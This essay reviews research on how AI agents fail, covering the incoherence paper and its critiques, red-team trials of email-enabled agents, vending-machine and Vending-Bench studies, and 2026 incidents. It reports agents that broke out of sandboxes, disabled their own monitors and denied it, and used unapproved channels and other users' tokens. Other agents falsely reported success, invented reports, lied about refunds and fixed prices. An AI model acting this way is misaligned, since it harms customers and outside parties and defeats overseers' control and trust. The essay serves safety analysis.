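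Averaging several answers also makes errors more consistent. The average of E independent answers has the same bias as a single answer, but its variance is E times smaller. If a model's squared bias and variance are both 1, averaging four answers reduces its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2 (0.25/1.25). Averaging can't help once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

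In an example from Hägele and colleagues, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but starts reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

### Does inconsistency make a model safer?

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence ignores how large the errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent by this measure, yet it nearly always hits its target. If the target were harmful, this incoherence would not make the model safe. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. The small models in the imitation experiment also had a high bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is weak evidence about models that pursue a different goal.

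In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points. They said that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. Their revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

RobertM accepts that the paper could have reported an honest result about task length, but that result could have another explanation. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can probably justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model is reasoning. This objection applies best to multiple-choice questions. The programming tasks had no answer options, yet longer attempts at them also failed in less consistent ways.

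The reply also distinguished consistency across attempts from consistency within one attempt. Claude's five Vending-Bench runs, for example, turned out very differently, but in the run that ended with a report to the FBI, it acted on one false belief for hundreds of messages. A supplier or police officer who received such messages would have trouble telling this kind of accident from the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

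Hägele and colleagues also name a kind of error that their tests barely cover. Bias has two possible sources:

bias = (behavior − training objective) + (training objective − intended objective)

A more capable model may follow its training objective more closely and reliably, which would shrink the first term and the variance. But if the developers chose a bad objective, the second term remains. The paper therefore recommends more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

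### Agents with real email accounts

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied accidents on real computers. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and broad control over isolated virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

One researcher made four attempts to trap agents in loops. In the first, an agent called Ash had to check its files until nothing had changed. It waited about three minutes and stopped, as it should have. The researcher then told Ash to record the time of each check in a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash correctly warned that this would waste resources, but it left both programs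 running and offered to build a larger version.

In the third attempt, another agent, Flux, mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare notes with the supposed copy. Ash identified the mistake but did not step in, and Flux sorted it out after about six minutes.

For the last attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The conversation went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of what a typical Vending-Bench run uses. This is weak evidence of confusion, since the agents were doing as they were told. The greater concern is that neither agent had a reason to stop. Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely, and the researcher who started the conversation did not own either agent.

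Ash did more damage when a researcher emailed it a made-up password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher more than once to confirm, but the researcher had no authority over the account, and Ash never asked its owner. It then wiped its local email setup and reported success, although the message was still on the provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the email software.

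Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate rates, so these cases show only that such failures can happen.

### Near misses at the vending machines

Andon Labs' safety report from August 2025 covers seven real vending machines in company offices, where customers often tried to trick the agents. During a "happy hour", Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, and to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It later estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. It asked Andon Labs for help and eventually canceled the orders.

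Some customers copied an employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person had to approve every purchase. Human review also stopped an agent's email to MIT asking to license new algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget.

Such checks become harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is a serious mistake, and each agent makes 100 decisions a day. A single agent makes a serious mistake about every 100 days, while 10,000 agents together make 100 a day. Reviewers who catch 95% of those mistakes miss five a day. If they have time to review only a tenth of the decisions, they miss about 90. A more reliable model can therefore cause more accidents if people use it much more widely.

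An agent can also mislead the people who check its work. When an Andon Labs employee asked for the latest safety inspection report, an agent running on gpt-oss-20b invented one, with a date, findings and a link. In a factory, an invented report could hide a real fault. GPT-5 said it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts when it did not, and maintained the claim when questioned. Andon Labs notes that deception can be hard to tell from forgetfulness or hallucination.

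Agents that talked to one another also drifted into grandiose language. When staff were slow to handle some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive wrote about a nuclear payment apocalypse and created a string of meaningless tasks. In extreme cases, this urgency kept agents from using their tools efficiently. But Andon Labs saw no agent take actions that matched the language, and none resisted maintenance or shutdown.

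### Persistence or evasion?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (2026) reports on this attack and similar incidents at Anthropic. Much of the blame fell on small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on difficult or impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat.

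The human side of the breach resembles an industrial accident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but staff decided not to stop the evaluation. The agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and another team had seen an agent use it a month earlier. The agents fit the picture of a hot mess less well. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that agents can now collaborate through unapproved channels and get around technical controls.

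OpenAI sometimes reacted slowly even when its monitoring worked. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (2026), an agent reached an outside service without permission on September 20. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. In June, an agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines had entered an Australian health portal without authorization. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September.

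In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had instructions not to send messages in the workplace chat, and it took this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then denied doing so.

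The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but has no satisfying explanation for it. An over-persistent agent keeps working toward its goal when it should stop or ask. In Pokémon, weaker models persisted in searching a blank wall for an exit. A more capable agent may find a way past an obstacle, which is harmful if the obstacle is a security control.

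Forgetting may explain some incidents. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. But forgetting can't fully explain the October cases. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards before they weakened them.

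Mowshowitz had already rejected the milder interpretation in *openai shares some alignment problems*, after OpenAI's disclosures in July. He sees a model that gets around its restrictions to finish a task, when the user obviously wouldn't want it to, as the most classic alignment failure. Better memory for instructions would make such incidents rarer but wouldn't remove the underlying problem.

To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give an agent many versions of a task in which an unclear instruction might justify switching off a notification. The notification would be a safety alert in some versions and an ordinary status message in others. If the agent switched off both equally often, an overly broad reading of the instruction would be enough to explain its behavior. If it switched off safety alerts more often, that would suggest a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI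 says it is developing tests for such a tendency.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores incidents by how far agents knowingly exceeded their task and how much they concealed. It lists 25 incidents that involve both, including five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs in any of these incidents. OpenAI's October cases come closer to that.

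### Capable models and simulated markets

Simulated businesses suggest that better play can bring new kinds of misconduct, so confusion may not be the main danger. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 made a record profit in February 2026, partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Claude World, quoting Andon Labs, reports that the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the simulated year. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them, and got a 40% discount. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete, it organized a price cartel. According to Futurism, it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later in the simulation.

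Behavior improved in one later model and worsened in another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and no longer used the other tactics. It also earned less than Opus 4.7, though honesty may not have been the reason. At its maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the harness compacted its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that this made it forget more. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to the old tactics. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

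Claude Opus 5 competed against two other companies' models in the Arena. The table uses figures from TechFeed.

| Model | Earnings (rounded) | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $7,400 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $7,000 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | $3,200 | 1 |

Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and hid this from Kimi K3 for a week, while Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 noted price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, then moved toward similar arrangements anyway. Over six runs, Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds.

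Breaking agreements did not put Opus 5 ahead of Sol, so misconduct isn't necessary for good results. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which refunded none. But the models had instructions to maximize profits, and the score did not directly penalize lies. A model that lies under these conditions may be following its objective coherently, and that kind of bias remains when a model becomes more reliable.

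Models have misbehaved in similar ways outside business simulations. In 2025, researchers found that some models tampered with the game when they were losing at chess. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 4.6 lacked the credentials for a programming task, so it found another user's access token and used it without permission.

It is unclear how far the simulated results carry over to real businesses. TechFeed reports that in Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among the company's recent models. A model might also lie more freely because it recognizes that it is in a simulation. Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from the real world, as people can with video games. The real vending machines of 2025 can't settle the question, because the older models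 that ran them mostly had the opposite fault of giving too much away.
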